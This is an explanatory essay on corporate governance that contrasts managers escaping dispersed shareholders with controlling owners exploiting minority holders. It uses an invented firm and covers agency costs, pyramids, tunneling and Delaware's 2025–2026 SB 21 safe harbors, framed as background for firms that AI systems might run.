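# Managers, controlling owners and AI: which corporate conflict would an AI-run, human-owned firm resemble?

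## Ownership, control, and managers who escape dispersed owners

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that settle who decides what a company does and who gets the money it makes. When these are different people, they can come into conflict, and law and economics have studied two forms of that conflict. In one, a manager (someone who runs the firm on its owners' behalf and whom the owners can legally dismiss) escapes the supervision of many small owners. In the other, a controller (a party that can decide what the firm does and that the other shareholders cannot remove) takes value from shareholders too small to outvote it. AI systems may come to make the ordinary and strategic decisions of firms whose shares humans still hold. The two conflicts have different remedies, so it matters which one, if either, such a firm would resemble. The conflict between managers and scattered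 owners has the longer literature, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

### A company worth $100 million

Alder Pumps, an invented manufacturer, is worth $100 million and has one million shares worth $100 each. The chief executive owns 50,000 shares, or 5%. The other 950,000 are split equally among 9,500 people, who each own 100 shares, worth $10,000, or one ten-thousandth of the company.

Each share carries cash-flow rights, a claim on the firm's profits and value. If Alder earns $8 million in a year after paying its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, the board may pay out $3 million as a dividend, or $3 a share, which gives a small holder with 100 shares $300. The other $5 million stays in the company for new plant. Shareholders usually cannot require a dividend, and they benefit from the retained money only if it makes their shares worth more.

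Shares also carry control rights, the power to decide what the firm does, but these rights are limited. Each Alder share gives one vote at the annual meeting, where the holders elect a board of directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, set her pay and can dismiss her. They also approve large purchases. Shareholders vote directly on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger, but not on where to build a factory or what to charge for a pump.

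Between elections, the law relies on fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another. Directors and executives must take reasonable care and must not use their position to enrich themselves, and shareholders can sue over a breach. The duty works much better against self-dealing than against waste. If the chief executive sells Alder a warehouse of her own at twice its value, a court can make her pay the money back. But if she builds a headquarters nobody needs, a court will probably not intervene, because judges do not replace a business judgement made in good faith with their own. *Agency Costs in Controlled Companies* (Rachagan, 2006) makes this point about judges in its discussion of company law in Malaysia and Singapore.

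### Berle and Means on who controls

The classic account of how owners lost control of corporations is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932). It argues that an investor in a modern corporation has given up the position of independent owner for one in which he may be "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

This rested on a definition and a count, both of which Means (1931) had already published at greater length in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. Means distinguished between having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it, and managing it. A child may own a business that a guardian controls and a hired superintendent runs. He proposed that, for practical purposes, control of a corporation lies with whoever has the actual power to select the board, or a majority of it. That power may come from votes, a legal device,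 or pressure that rests on no legal right.

Means then classified the 200 largest American non-financial corporations at the end of 1929. These 42 railroads, 52 utilities and 106 industrial firms held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth. The percentages below are his, and the numbers of firms are the book's, as *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) reports them. Some counts include half a firm because Means split a few firms between two groups that shared control.

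| Who held ultimate control | Firms | Share of the 200 | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, with no holder large enough to dominate | 88½ | 44% | 58% |
| A group using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 41 | 21% | 22% |
| A holder with a large block short of a majority | 46½ | 23% | 14% |
| A majority owner | 10 | 5% | 2% |
| A private owner with about 80% or more | 12 | 6% | 4% |
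| A receiver, after insolvency | 2 | 1% | negligible |

The article and the book agree (88½ of 200 is 44.25%, though Cheffins and Bank print 45%), but it is less clear what the figures prove. Management controlled fewer than half of the firms, and it controlled most of the wealth only because the biggest firms had the most scattered owners. Means also did not observe control directly in most of these cases. Cheffins and Bank point out that only 21 of the 88½ firms met his plain test, which was that no holder had about 20% of the votes or more. For the rest, he either presumed that management was in charge or traced control to a corporate shareholder run by its own managers. Means acknowledged that he had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the 200 firms and that many of the percentages were careful guesses.

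His best single case, the Pennsylvania Railroad, involves no guessing, because a congressional committee had identified the real owners behind the brokers' names on its share register. The largest, a savings association for the railroad's employees, held 0.34% of the stock. The top twenty together held 2.7%, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1%.

### Why small owners do not supervise

Means observed that a small shareholder in a company with dispersed owners can stay away from the meeting that elects the board, attend and cast a vote that will not count, or sign a proxy, which hands the vote to a committee. The existing management appoints that committee, so managers can "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope chooses the cardinals and the cardinals choose the next Pope.

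The 9,500 small holders of Alder could still throw the board out if they acted together. Suppose one of them suspects waste that costs the company $1 million. Proving it and writing to all the others would cost her $50,000. If the campaign succeeds, she will have spent that $50,000 to gain $100 on her 100 shares, while nearly all of the $1 million goes to holders who did nothing. In general, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares gains by acting alone only if *s* times the total gain exceeds the cost, which here means a stake above 5%.

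Sharing the cost of the campaign does not solve the problem. Split among 9,500 small holders, the campaign costs each of them $5.26 and brings in $100, so all of them should want it to happen. But each does better still if only the others pay, because a higher share price also benefits holders who don't contribute. This free-rider problem applies to reading the accounts as much as to fighting elections. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* describes scattered shareholders as "rationally apathetic": when they voted at all, they usually approved whatever the company recommended.

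Challengers are also at a disadvantage because, as Means noted, those in control can charge the cost of defending themselves to the corporation. His example of how hard it could be to remove them is John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s 1929 campaign against the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Rockefeller had 14.5% of the votes, eminent lawyers and one of the most famous names in the country, but the entire board supported the chairman. Four days before the meeting, both sides were reportedly claiming a majority of some kind. Rockefeller won with 59% of the outstanding votes, but a holder with 100 shares would not have attempted such a challenge.

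### Agency costs

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors who look after other people's money will not watch it as carefully as partners watch their own. Economists lacked a way to say how much this costs and why anyone puts up with it until Jensen and Meckling (1976) supplied one in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

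Agency costs are the sum of three items. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent, including through budgets, operating rules and the design of pay. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad behaviour. Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile.

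Suppose an unwatched chief executive at Alder would cost the other holders $950,000 a year. An outside audit for $100,000 and a reporting system that costs her $20,000 might reduce that loss to $300,000, for total agency costs of $420,000. Another $200,000 of auditing might reduce the loss by only $50,000 more, in which case the owners should not buy it. A firm with no residual loss would probably be spending too much on preventing it, which is why Jensen and Meckling insist that a manager's failure to maximise the firm's value is consistent with efficiency.

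### The stake inequality

How badly an agent will behave depends heavily on how much of the damage falls on the agent. Let a decision-maker hold a fraction *a* of the firm's cash-flow rights. Some benefit would cost the firm *C* dollars and is worth *B* dollars to her. Taking it gives her *B* and lowers the value of her own shares by *aC*, so she comes out ahead when

*B* > *aC*.

Divide both sides by *C* and write *b* for *B/C*, the benefit's worth to her per dollar it costs the firm. The condition becomes

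*b* > *a*.

A sole owner (*a* = 1) takes only benefits worth at least what they cost. Anyone with a smaller stake also takes benefits for which *b* lies between *a* and 1, all of which destroy value.

Alder's chief executive owns 5% of the company (*a* = 0.05). She is considering private use of a company aircraft, which would cost Alder $1 million and is worth $200,000 to her, so *b* = 0.2. Her shares would lose $50,000, leaving her $150,000 better off. The other shareholders would lose $950,000, making the combined net loss $800,000. She would turn the aircraft down if she owned the whole company, and would be indifferent if she owned exactly 20%.

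The other shareholders would gain by paying her to give up the aircraft, since any sum between $150,000 and $950,000 would leave both sides better off. They don't offer it, partly because of the free-rider problem and partly because they may never learn of the aircraft, or could not stop her from taking another perk next year.

How much of this loss the outside shareholders bear depends on what they foresaw when they bought. Suppose the chief executive founded Alder, owned all of it, and sold 95% to the public. Buyers who expect the aircraft will value the company at $99 million and pay $950,000 less for their shares. Add the $50,000 she loses on the shares she keeps, and she has paid the full $1 million for something worth $200,000 to her. She would be better off if she could commit before the sale not to take it. Jensen and Meckling use this reasoning to explain why managers themselves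 hire independent auditors and why firms voluntarily provide accounts to their shareholders. The argument is weaker for a manager who arrives long after the sale, and weaker still where buyers misjudge what they are getting.

The inequality leaves out punishment. If the chief executive faces a probability *p* of losing something worth *L* to her, she takes the benefit only when *B* > *aC* + *pL*. In the aircraft example, *pL* has to reach $150,000 to deter her, and a one-in-ten chance of losing a position worth $1.5 million would be enough. The inequality also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which restrain many managers, though nobody can write the amount of restraint into a contract.

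### How the standard remedies work

Becht, Bolton and Roell (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Control*, treat corporate governance as the problem of getting dispersed investors to act together, and list five mechanisms for addressing it: large investors, takeovers and voting contests, boards, executive pay, and fiduciary duties backed by class-action suits. Each can be read as an attempt to raise *a* or *pL*, or to find someone who gains from supervising.

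An independent board monitors managers on behalf of all shareholders. Its members neither work for the company nor do business with it. They see the accounts, hire the auditors, set the chief executive's pay and can remove her, so the 9,500 shareholders don't each have to do this work. The company pays for the board, so shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their shares, which avoids the free-rider problem. But independent directors are agents too. They hold few shares, depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, and may owe their seats to her goodwill. Becht and colleagues report that boards are widely perceived to be ineffective.

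Performance pay raises *a* directly, because shares and share options make the manager poorer when the firm loses value. But large stakes are expensive. To lift Alder's chief executive from 5% to the 20% at which she would give up the aircraft, the other holders would have to give her $15 million in shares. In a company worth $100 billion, even a 5% stake is worth $5 billion. Managers of larger firms accordingly tend to own smaller percentages. In a 1995 sample of 4,202 American corporations that Cheffins and Bank cite, directors and officers together owned 21% on average, but only 1.5% in the largest 420. Because performance pay follows the share price, it also rewards managers for a rising market and tempts them to make the accounts look better than they should.

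In a hostile takeover, a bidder makes an offer directly to the shareholders without the board's support. If years of waste have pushed Alder's shares from $100 down to $80, a bidder could offer $90, buy the company, dismiss the management and restore the shares' value to $100. The threat of a takeover may also discipline managers who never receive a bid. But the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1980 that free-riding is a problem here too. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed should refuse $90 and keep a share that will soon be worth $100, and if everyone reasons that way, the bid fails. Bidders partly overcome this by quietly buying shares before they announce a bid. A bidder who buys 50,000 shares at $80 makes $1 million on them, even after paying the full $100 for all the rest.

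Activist investors challenge management without buying the whole firm. An activist acquires perhaps 6% of the shares, argues publicly for changes, and nominates rival candidates for the board. A small holder had too little to gain from stopping the $1 million of waste, but a 6% holder would gain $60,000 at a cost of $50,000. The activist still has to win over other shareholders, which usually takes a conspicuous failure by management. Means describes the Childs restaurant chain, whose management lost such a vote in 1929 after critics accused it of trying to turn customers into vegetarians. However, a shareholder with a large enough stake to discipline managers may also be able to exploit the other shareholders.

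### A test: what managers did when takeovers became harder

If the threat of takeover restrains managers, removing it should change what they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this using the business combination laws that thirty American states passed between 1985 and 1991. For a period of years, these laws stop a bidder who has bought a large stake without the board's approval from merging with the company or selling off its assets. The delay can make a hostile bid financially unworkable.

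A state may pass such a law when its local firms are already in trouble, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. Bertrand and Mullainathan could avoid this problem because an American company is protected by the law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where its factories are. They compared factories in the same state and the same years, some owned by companies that a new law had just shielded and others by companies that it had not. A local slump would affect both groups alike. They used the Census Bureau's records of individual manufacturing plants from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s.

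Wages rose at the shielded companies, most of all for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profitability fell. The higher wages were not in themselves a waste, since they moved money from owners to employees, but the fall in productivity is harder to excuse. The pattern is also evidence against a popular picture of unsupervised managers as empire-builders. These managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid trouble, such as fights over pay, plant closures and risky new sites. In terms of the inequality, the benefit *B* was an easier working life.

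The study's design is good, but the laws may have changed less than it assumes. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the poison pill, which lets a board threaten to sell discounted new shares to everyone except a hostile bidder. Boards that could adopt a pill had a strong defence whether or not their state passed a statute. So either the statutes added something to the pill, or part of the measured effect has another cause. The study is decent evidence that managers slacken when they feel safe, but weaker evidence on the value of this kind of law.

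### Was ownership ever so dispersed?

Holderness (2009), in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that American companies have no large owners. He drew a random sample of 375 listed companies as of 1995 and collected the ownership figures by hand from their regulatory filings. In 96% of them, at least one shareholder held 5% or more of the stock, and such blockholders together owned an average of 39%. Where a company had a blockholder, the largest block averaged 26%, and in just over half of the cases it belonged to a family. By these measures ownership in the United States looks much like ownership in other countries, and if he is right, economists have spent decades studying the wrong conflict.

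Cheffins and Bank answer mainly by pointing to firm size. Holderness's sample includes both large and small listed companies, while Berle and Means wrote about very large ones. Among the 500 largest American public companies in one study of mid-1990s data, 61% had no holder with 10% of the shares and 86% had none with 20%. Size does not explain everything, though. A survey of 1,309 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1997 found no 5% holder in 49% of them, even though Holderness's sample is in effect a random draw from much the same population. His hand-collected figures may be better than the commercial databases that others used. But when Standard & Poor's reworked its share indices in 2004, it found founders, insiders, governments or other companies with combined stakes above 10% in only 30% of its mid-sized firms and 36% of its small ones. Those figures are hard to reconcile with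 the view that family blocks are widespread.

The dispute is partly about what counts as control. A federal committee studied the 200 largest companies of 1938 and found no centre of control in only 61 of them. Using the same figures in 1945, the economist Robert Gordon concluded that a small, compact group controlled the company through its own shares in probably fewer than a third of the independent firms. The difference came largely from companies in which two or more families held minority stakes and might not have voted together. By 1963, according to a study that counted a 10% block as enough for ownership control, 169 of the 200 largest companies had no such block. Dispersion among the largest American companies seems to have been partial when Berle and Means described it and to have become more complete afterwards. It was never as common among ordinary listed companies.

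A holder with 5% is also not a controller, though a family with 26% may be. At Alder, 5% is the stake at which a holder begins to gain more from supervising the manager than the supervision costs, so a blockholder of that size may resolve the manager's conflict.

Since the 1950s, shares have also moved from individuals to institutions that invest other people's savings, such as pension funds, mutual funds and insurers. *Owners of the World's Listed Companies* (OECD, 2019) reports that institutions held 41% of the value of listed companies worldwide, and 72% in the United States, at the end of 2017. Today, Alder's 9,500 small holders would mostly own it through a few dozen funds, few enough for the fund managers to talk to one another.

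It is less certain that they have reason to. Say a fund company holds 8% of Alder for its savers and charges them 0.1% a year. Stopping the $1 million of waste adds $80,000 to the savers' accounts and $80 to the fund company's annual fee. Rival funds that own Alder get the same rise in share value without doing anything. The free-rider problem therefore recurs among fund companies, which hold almost none of the cash-flow rights themselves. The trust departments of American banks are a precedent. A 1968 congressional study found that in nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of 49 banks held 5% or more of the common stock. Cheffins and Bank recount that the banks generally followed the "Wall Street rule" of selling the shares if they disliked the management, although some writers had announced that bankers now ruled industry. Pension funds have since become more assertive, in part because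 American regulation obliges them to vote their shares responsibly.

Outside the United States and Britain, the usual way to address the conflict between managers and shareholders is to leave ownership and control partly concentrated in the hands of large shareholders. Becht and colleagues find that this is the favoured mechanism in most countries. Large shareholders have enough at stake to make supervising managers worthwhile, and enough votes to enforce that supervision.

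## Controlling owners who exploit minority holders

A shareholder with enough votes to discipline managers can also give them orders. Suppose a family, the Lunds, buys just over half of Alder Pumps. The family now elects the board, and the chief executive keeps her job as long as the family wants her. The other shareholders can worry less about her wasting money, because the family bears about half of any loss, but they now have to worry that the family will use its control at their expense.

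The other holders cannot vote the Lunds out because together they have less than half the votes, and a hostile bidder cannot buy control unless the family agrees to sell. The Lunds may also own other businesses. If one of these is a foundry that sells castings to Alder, the price Alder pays for them determines how much of its money goes to the family. The minority holders' main comfort is that the family bears part of any damage it does to Alder, though its share of the loss can be much smaller than its share of the votes.

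### Who controls large firms

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, looked for the controllers of the twenty largest listed firms in each of 27 rich economies at the end of 1995. Where a company held the shares, they traced its owners up through each layer of ownership. A holder counted as the controller if it had more than 20% of the votes at every link in the chain. By this test 36% of the firms had no controller, families controlled 30%, and the state controlled 18%. Banks, other companies and a few odd cases made up the rest.

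All twenty British firms and sixteen of the twenty American ones had no controller, while almost all firms in Argentina, Greece and Austria had one. Smaller firms had controllers more often. Among companies worth a little over $500 million, only 24% had none, and only 11% when the threshold for control was 10%.

These averages give Austria the same weight as the United States, which has far more of the world's stock market value, so they describe the typical country better than the typical dollar invested. The 20% line is also an assumption about who controls a firm. It seems reasonable for families, since a family member was chief executive or held a chairman's or vice-chairman's title in at least 69% of the family-controlled firms.

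Later counts gave similar results. *The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders*, an unfinished draft by Bebchuk and Hamdani, cites studies which found that only about 37% of Western European firms had dispersed owners and that a single shareholder controlled more than two-thirds of East Asian firms. In the United States, the number of controlled firms in the S&P 1500 index rose from 87 in 2002 to 114 in 2012. *Corporate Control Around the World*, by Aminadav and Papaioannou, traced the controllers of more than 40,000 listed firms in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012, and still found large differences in who controls them.

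### Control with a small share of the profits

If every share has one vote, a family that wants half the votes must buy half the company. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, analyse three ways to get those votes while owning less.

The simplest way to give an owner a larger share of the votes than of the equity is to issue two classes of shares with different voting rights. If Alder attached all its votes to 125,000 of its million shares and the Lunds held those shares, they would have complete control with 12.5% of the cash-flow rights. Investor, the Wallenberg family's Swedish holding company, once had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7% of its equity. Such extremes are unusual. Among the large firms that La Porta and colleagues studied, a holder needed an average of 18.6% of the capital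 to get 20% of the votes.

Pyramids are more common, and accounted for 26% of the firms in that sample that had a controller. In a pyramid, a family controls a company that controls another company. Say the Lunds own just over half of a listed company called Lund Holdings, which owns just over half of Northern Industries, also listed, which owns just over half of Alder. The family chooses Lund Holdings' board, which chooses Northern's, which chooses Alder's. The family therefore controls Alder, but its share of Alder's profits is roughly halved at each level. If Alder pays a $3 million dividend and every company passes on what it receives, about $1.5 million reaches Northern, $750,000 reaches Lund Holdings and $375,000, or 12.5% of the total, reaches the family.

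With stakes *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on down to *s*ₙ, the family's share of the bottom company's cash flow is

*a* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ,

and by adding levels it can make *a* as small as it likes. In the mid-1990s Li Ka-shing's family held 35% of Cheung Kong, which held 43.9% of Hutchison Whampoa, then the third most valuable company in Hong Kong. Multiplying the two gives the family about 15% of Hutchison's cash flow. The method is older than that: Means had already found such chains of holding companies in the America of 1929.

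Companies can also own shares in each other. Suppose two firms each hold 40% of the other and the Lunds directly hold 11% of both. The family then controls 51% of the votes in each firm, its own 11% plus the other firm's 40%. Because the two firms own the cross-held shares, the profits ultimately belong to the holders of the remaining 60%, and the family's portion is 11/60, or about 18%. In general, the family's portion is *a* = *s*/(1 − *h*), where *s* is its direct stake and *h* is the cross-held fraction. Outsiders find such cross-holdings harder to understand than a pyramid.

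### What a holder with 12.5% will do

By the stake inequality, someone with a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights takes any benefit worth more than *a* dollars for each dollar it costs the firm. The aircraft would cost Alder $1 million and give its user $200,000 of enjoyment. If the Lunds owned half of Alder directly, they would turn it down, because their share of the cost would be $500,000. They would also turn it down if they controlled Alder through a two-level pyramid, where their share would be $250,000. With three levels their share is only $125,000, so they take the aircraft and gain $75,000. The outside shareholders of Alder bear $500,000 of the remaining cost, those of Northern bear $250,000, and those of Lund Holdings bear $125,000.

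Bebchuk and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the value destroyed. Let *N* be the net loss to everyone together, which is the cost to the firm minus the controller's benefit *B*. The controller goes ahead when

*N* < *B* × (1 − *a*)/*a*.

| Levels in the pyramid | Controller's cash-flow rights | Net loss it will tolerate for each $1 of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | up to $1 |
| 2 | 25% | up to $3 |
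| 3 | 12.5% | up to $7 |
| 4 | 6.25% | up to $15 |

The loss a controller will tolerate grows much faster than the controller's stake shrinks. This affects what the firm keeps as well as what it buys. Suppose owning some division gives the controller a private benefit equal to 5% of the division's value. A controller with half the cash-flow rights will sell it for anything over 105% of its value, but one with a tenth will sell only above 145%. Bebchuk and colleagues predict that firms whose controllers hold small stakes will hoard cash and grow into conglomerates.

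A manager who owned 12.5% would face the same calculation, except that she could lose her job. The Lunds, like majority owners, cannot be removed, which eliminates most of the expected penalty *pL* from their side of the inequality. Lawsuits can still hurt them, and so can a bad reputation if they need to raise money again. Critics accused the Russian firm Menatep of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. When Menatep bought another oil company, shares in one of that company's subsidiaries fell sharply.

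A controlling owner's large stake protects minority holders less against transfers than against waste. Suppose Alder overpays the Lunds' foundry by $1 million. If the family owns the whole foundry, it receives the full $1 million but bears only its share of Alder's loss, so it profits at any stake in Alder below 100%, unless moving the money is costly or the law intervenes. The family makes $500,000 if it holds half of Alder's shares and $875,000 if it holds 12.5%.

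### Tunneling

*Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) defines tunneling as a controlling shareholder's removal of a company's assets or profits for its own gain. The term comes from the Czech Republic, where people likened the removal of company assets to carrying them out through a tunnel. The definition excludes bad management and jobs for relatives. A controller can tunnel by selling the company overpriced supplies, making it guarantee the controller's loans, or taking a business opportunity that belonged to it. A controller can also increase its share of the company without moving any assets, by issuing itself cheap new shares or buying out minority holders at too low a price.

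Much of this is legal, even in countries with honest and competent courts. The Peronnet family controlled a French company, SARL Peronnet, in which an outside firm called SAICO held a minority stake. The family set up a second company that it owned entirely. This company bought land, borrowed money and built a warehouse. It then leased the warehouse to SARL Peronnet and used the rent to repay the loan, so SARL Peronnet paid for a warehouse that belonged to the family. SAICO sued, arguing that SARL Peronnet could have built the warehouse for itself.

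SAICO lost. The court noted that SARL Peronnet's sales had grown and that SAICO had shared in the growth. It concluded that the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose and did not exist solely to benefit the family, which was enough under French law. It did not ask whether the rent was fair. Johnson and colleagues expect that an American or British court would have been very suspicious unless the family could show an independent valuation of the lease or approval by independent directors.

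Johnson and colleagues take their example of a financial transaction from Germany. Volkswagen, which owned 75% of Audi, bought a small shareholder's stake at 145 marks a share, a price based on its own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a much larger block. Germany's Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, reasoning that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty. Johnson and colleagues chose cases that legal scholars consider typical of their countries. The cases show what courts allowed but don't measure how much money controllers take.

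### Following profits through Indian business groups

Controlling owners who divert profits, a practice called tunneling, don't record the diversion. *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, by Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, measures it indirectly. A family might control two firms, with 10% of the cash-flow rights in the first and 60% in the second. If the first firm earns an unexpected 100 rupees, the family's share is 10 rupees, but it rises to 60 if the family can move the money to the second firm. Part of any windfall at the first firm should therefore appear at the second, while a windfall at the second should stay there. This asymmetry distinguishes tunneling from mutual insurance, in which money would flow to whichever firm was in trouble.

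They used industry-wide booms and slumps as windfalls, since no single firm controls them. They predicted each firm's profit by multiplying its assets by the average return of the other firms in its industry, then compared the prediction with the profit the firm reported. The data covered about 18,600 annual reports by private Indian firms between 1989 and 1999, about 7,500 of them from firms in business groups.

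When industry conditions implied one more rupee of profit, an independent firm reported about 1.05 rupees more and a group firm only 0.75. Within groups, the firm in which directors held the largest stake kept the whole rupee, while the others kept 0.63. Group firms' profits also rose when their sister companies' industries boomed, and Bertrand and colleagues estimate that about 61% of the diverted money turned up elsewhere in the group. The rest may have gone to unlisted firms outside the data or been lost in the transfers. By the main measure of ownership, money came only from firms where the family's stake was low. The transfers appeared in miscellaneous and one-off items in the accounts, with no sign of them in operating profits.

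The measures of ownership were rough. The database did not identify the family's holdings, so Bertrand and colleagues used the shares held by directors or, alternatively, by small outside investors. When they split groups at the median of the second measure, the difference between high-stake and low-stake sources disappeared, but it returned when they used a different cutoff.

Siegel and Choudhury (2011) raise a more serious objection in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*. They report that an influential finding about Indian firms reverses once the analysis allows for differences in business strategy. For example, a firm whose costs are slow to adjust will respond differently to a boom from one whose costs are flexible, even if nobody is stealing. Differences in strategy could well explain why group firms gain less from a boom in their own industry, though it is less obvious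 why they would make those firms' profits follow a sister company's industry. Even so, the estimate that a quarter or more of each extra rupee went missing now looks insecure.

Two broader kinds of evidence suggest that minority holders do lose. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2001), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, compared 539 large firms in 27 countries and found that share prices were higher, relative to firm size, where the controller held more of the cash-flow rights and where the law protected minorities better. The stake inequality predicts this pattern, though well-run firms might differ from others in ways the comparison misses. Buyers also pay extra for a controlling block, presumably because it brings private benefits of control, which are gains the controller does not share with other holders. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a study of sales in the 1990s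 that found average premiums of 65% in Brazil, 37% in Italy and 27% in Israel.

### Remedies that attach to the deal

Minority holders cannot vote out an owner who has most of the votes, so the law instead regulates what the controller may do with the company. Suppose the Lunds own just over half of Alder directly and propose that it buy their foundry, worth $12 million, for $20 million. This is a related-party transaction, a deal between the firm and someone who can influence its decision. If it goes through, Alder overpays by $8 million, and the minority's share of that, nearly $4 million, passes to the family.

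Disclosure has to come first, because no one can challenge a deal they do not know about. Alder would have to tell its shareholders who owns the foundry, how the parties set the price and what the directors knew about it. Publicity may deter the family, but it will not stop them if they are willing to be unpopular.

The board can also hand the negotiation to a committee of directors with no ties to the Lunds. The committee hires its own valuers and lawyers, bargains over the price, and must be free to refuse. It can learn things that scattered shareholders won't. Its weakness is that the Lunds elected its members and can decline to re-elect them.

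Under a majority-of-the-minority vote, the Lunds' 500,001 shares do not count, and the deal needs the support of most of the other 499,999. The minority holders cannot negotiate, and many will not read the papers. But voting takes far less time and money than running a campaign against a board, and here their votes can decide the outcome. The effect of not voting depends on the rule. If approval requires most of the minority's shares, unvoted shares count against the deal. If it requires most of the votes cast, and holders of only 300,000 shares vote, then 150,001 are enough to approve it.

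If a shareholder sues, a court can review the deal for fairness. Under entire fairness, the strictest American standard, the controller has to prove that both the process and the price were fair. A judge can order the Lunds to give back the $8 million that Alder overpaid. Courts examine deals far more closely under this standard than under the business judgement rule, which protects honest mistakes. But the review is slow, expensive and hard to predict, and some suits are brought mainly to extract a settlement.

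Finally, exit rights let minority holders leave on decent terms. An appraisal right lets a shareholder who opposes a merger ask a court to set a price for her shares. Another rule lets the minority sell on the same terms as the controller when control changes hands. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that this rule can block good sales, because the controller gets no extra payment for the private benefits it gives up. If those benefits were worth half the company and the controller had 20% of the cash-flow rights, it would turn down a buyer who could double the company's value. Exit also comes too late for a holder whose shares have already lost value through tunneling.

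### Delaware's approval procedures

Many of the largest American companies have their legal home in Delaware, where the rules on controllers' deals have changed repeatedly since 2014. That year the state's Supreme Court decided *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, which concerned a buyout by a shareholder with 43% of the votes. The buyer had said from the start that it would proceed only if both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders approved. The court held that when a controller accepts both conditions from the start, judges should apply the business judgement rule instead of reviewing the deal's fairness. The two protections complement each other because a committee can bargain for shareholders who cannot, and the shareholders can reject a deal that a timid committee accepts. A controller that used only one of them still faced fairness review, but the burden of proof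 moved to the shareholder who sued.

*Kahn* concerned a buyout, and for ten years it was unclear whether other deals needed the same treatment. In *Match Group* (2024) the court held that any controller who received something the other holders did not needed both protections to avoid fairness review, and that every member of the committee had to be independent.

The legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which amended the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) to require only one of the two protections for most deals. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that people widely saw the statute as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware after recent court decisions.

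| Deal with a controller | Needed to avoid fairness review after *Match Group* | Needed under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying out the minority and taking the company private | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |
| Any other deal that favours the controller | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |

A controller that meets these conditions has a safe harbor, which protects the controller and the directors from damages and from court orders undoing the deal (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*). A controller without this protection can still defend the deal as fair. In the minority vote, only votes cast count. The statute also makes it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors once the board has found that they meet the stock exchange's tests.

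Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) reports that, during the debate over the bill, academics objected that it might unconstitutionally limit the powers of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February 2026. According to the same article, the court held that the safe harbors did not take away jurisdiction that the state constitution guarantees to Chancery, and that the statute could constitutionally extinguish claims that had arisen before it passed.

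The ruling settles who may write the rule, but not whether the rule is good. Lawyers who advise companies have welcomed the result. Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026), another firm's note, credits the legislature with trying to restore predictability. Predictability is valuable when a company and its controller trade with each other every week. But at Alder, the Lunds could now sell the foundry without a minority vote, with the approval of a committee whose members owe them their seats. Johnson and colleagues described this trade-off about 25 years earlier in French and Italian law, which offered certainty but let insiders design unfair deals that complied with its wording. SB 21 moves Delaware somewhat in that direction.

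None of these procedures helps when the controller benefits without a deal between it and the company that others could approve. Bebchuk and Hamdani call this indirect tunneling. Alder might pay an outside supplier a generous price for steel, and in return the supplier might place orders with another Lund company. Alder might acquire a newspaper whose friendly coverage helps the family's other interests. Or it might pass up an opportunity and leave it to the family. A court that tried to police this would have to second-guess ordinary business decisions, so Bebchuk and Hamdani suggest that lawmakers require disclosure of the controller's other businesses or limit how many businesses one group may contain.

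### The defence of controllers

Minority holders may still be better off with a controller than without one. Ronald Gilson, a corporate law scholar, argued in 2006 that a controller can take private benefits in return for supervision that dispersed owners would never provide, and that researchers should separate controllers whose supervision is worth more to the minority than the benefits they take from those whose supervision is not. Suppose the Lunds own half of Alder, and each year they stop $1 million of managerial waste but overcharge the company by $600,000 for castings. The minority gains $500,000 from the supervision and loses $300,000 on the castings. It should prefer the Lunds to an unsupervised chief executive, though it would prefer an honest family to either. Evidence from India offers some support. *Diversification, Propping and Monitoring* found that investors valued group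 firms above independent ones a decade into India's economic reforms, and attributed the difference to better monitoring and to profit transfers that propped up other firms in the group.

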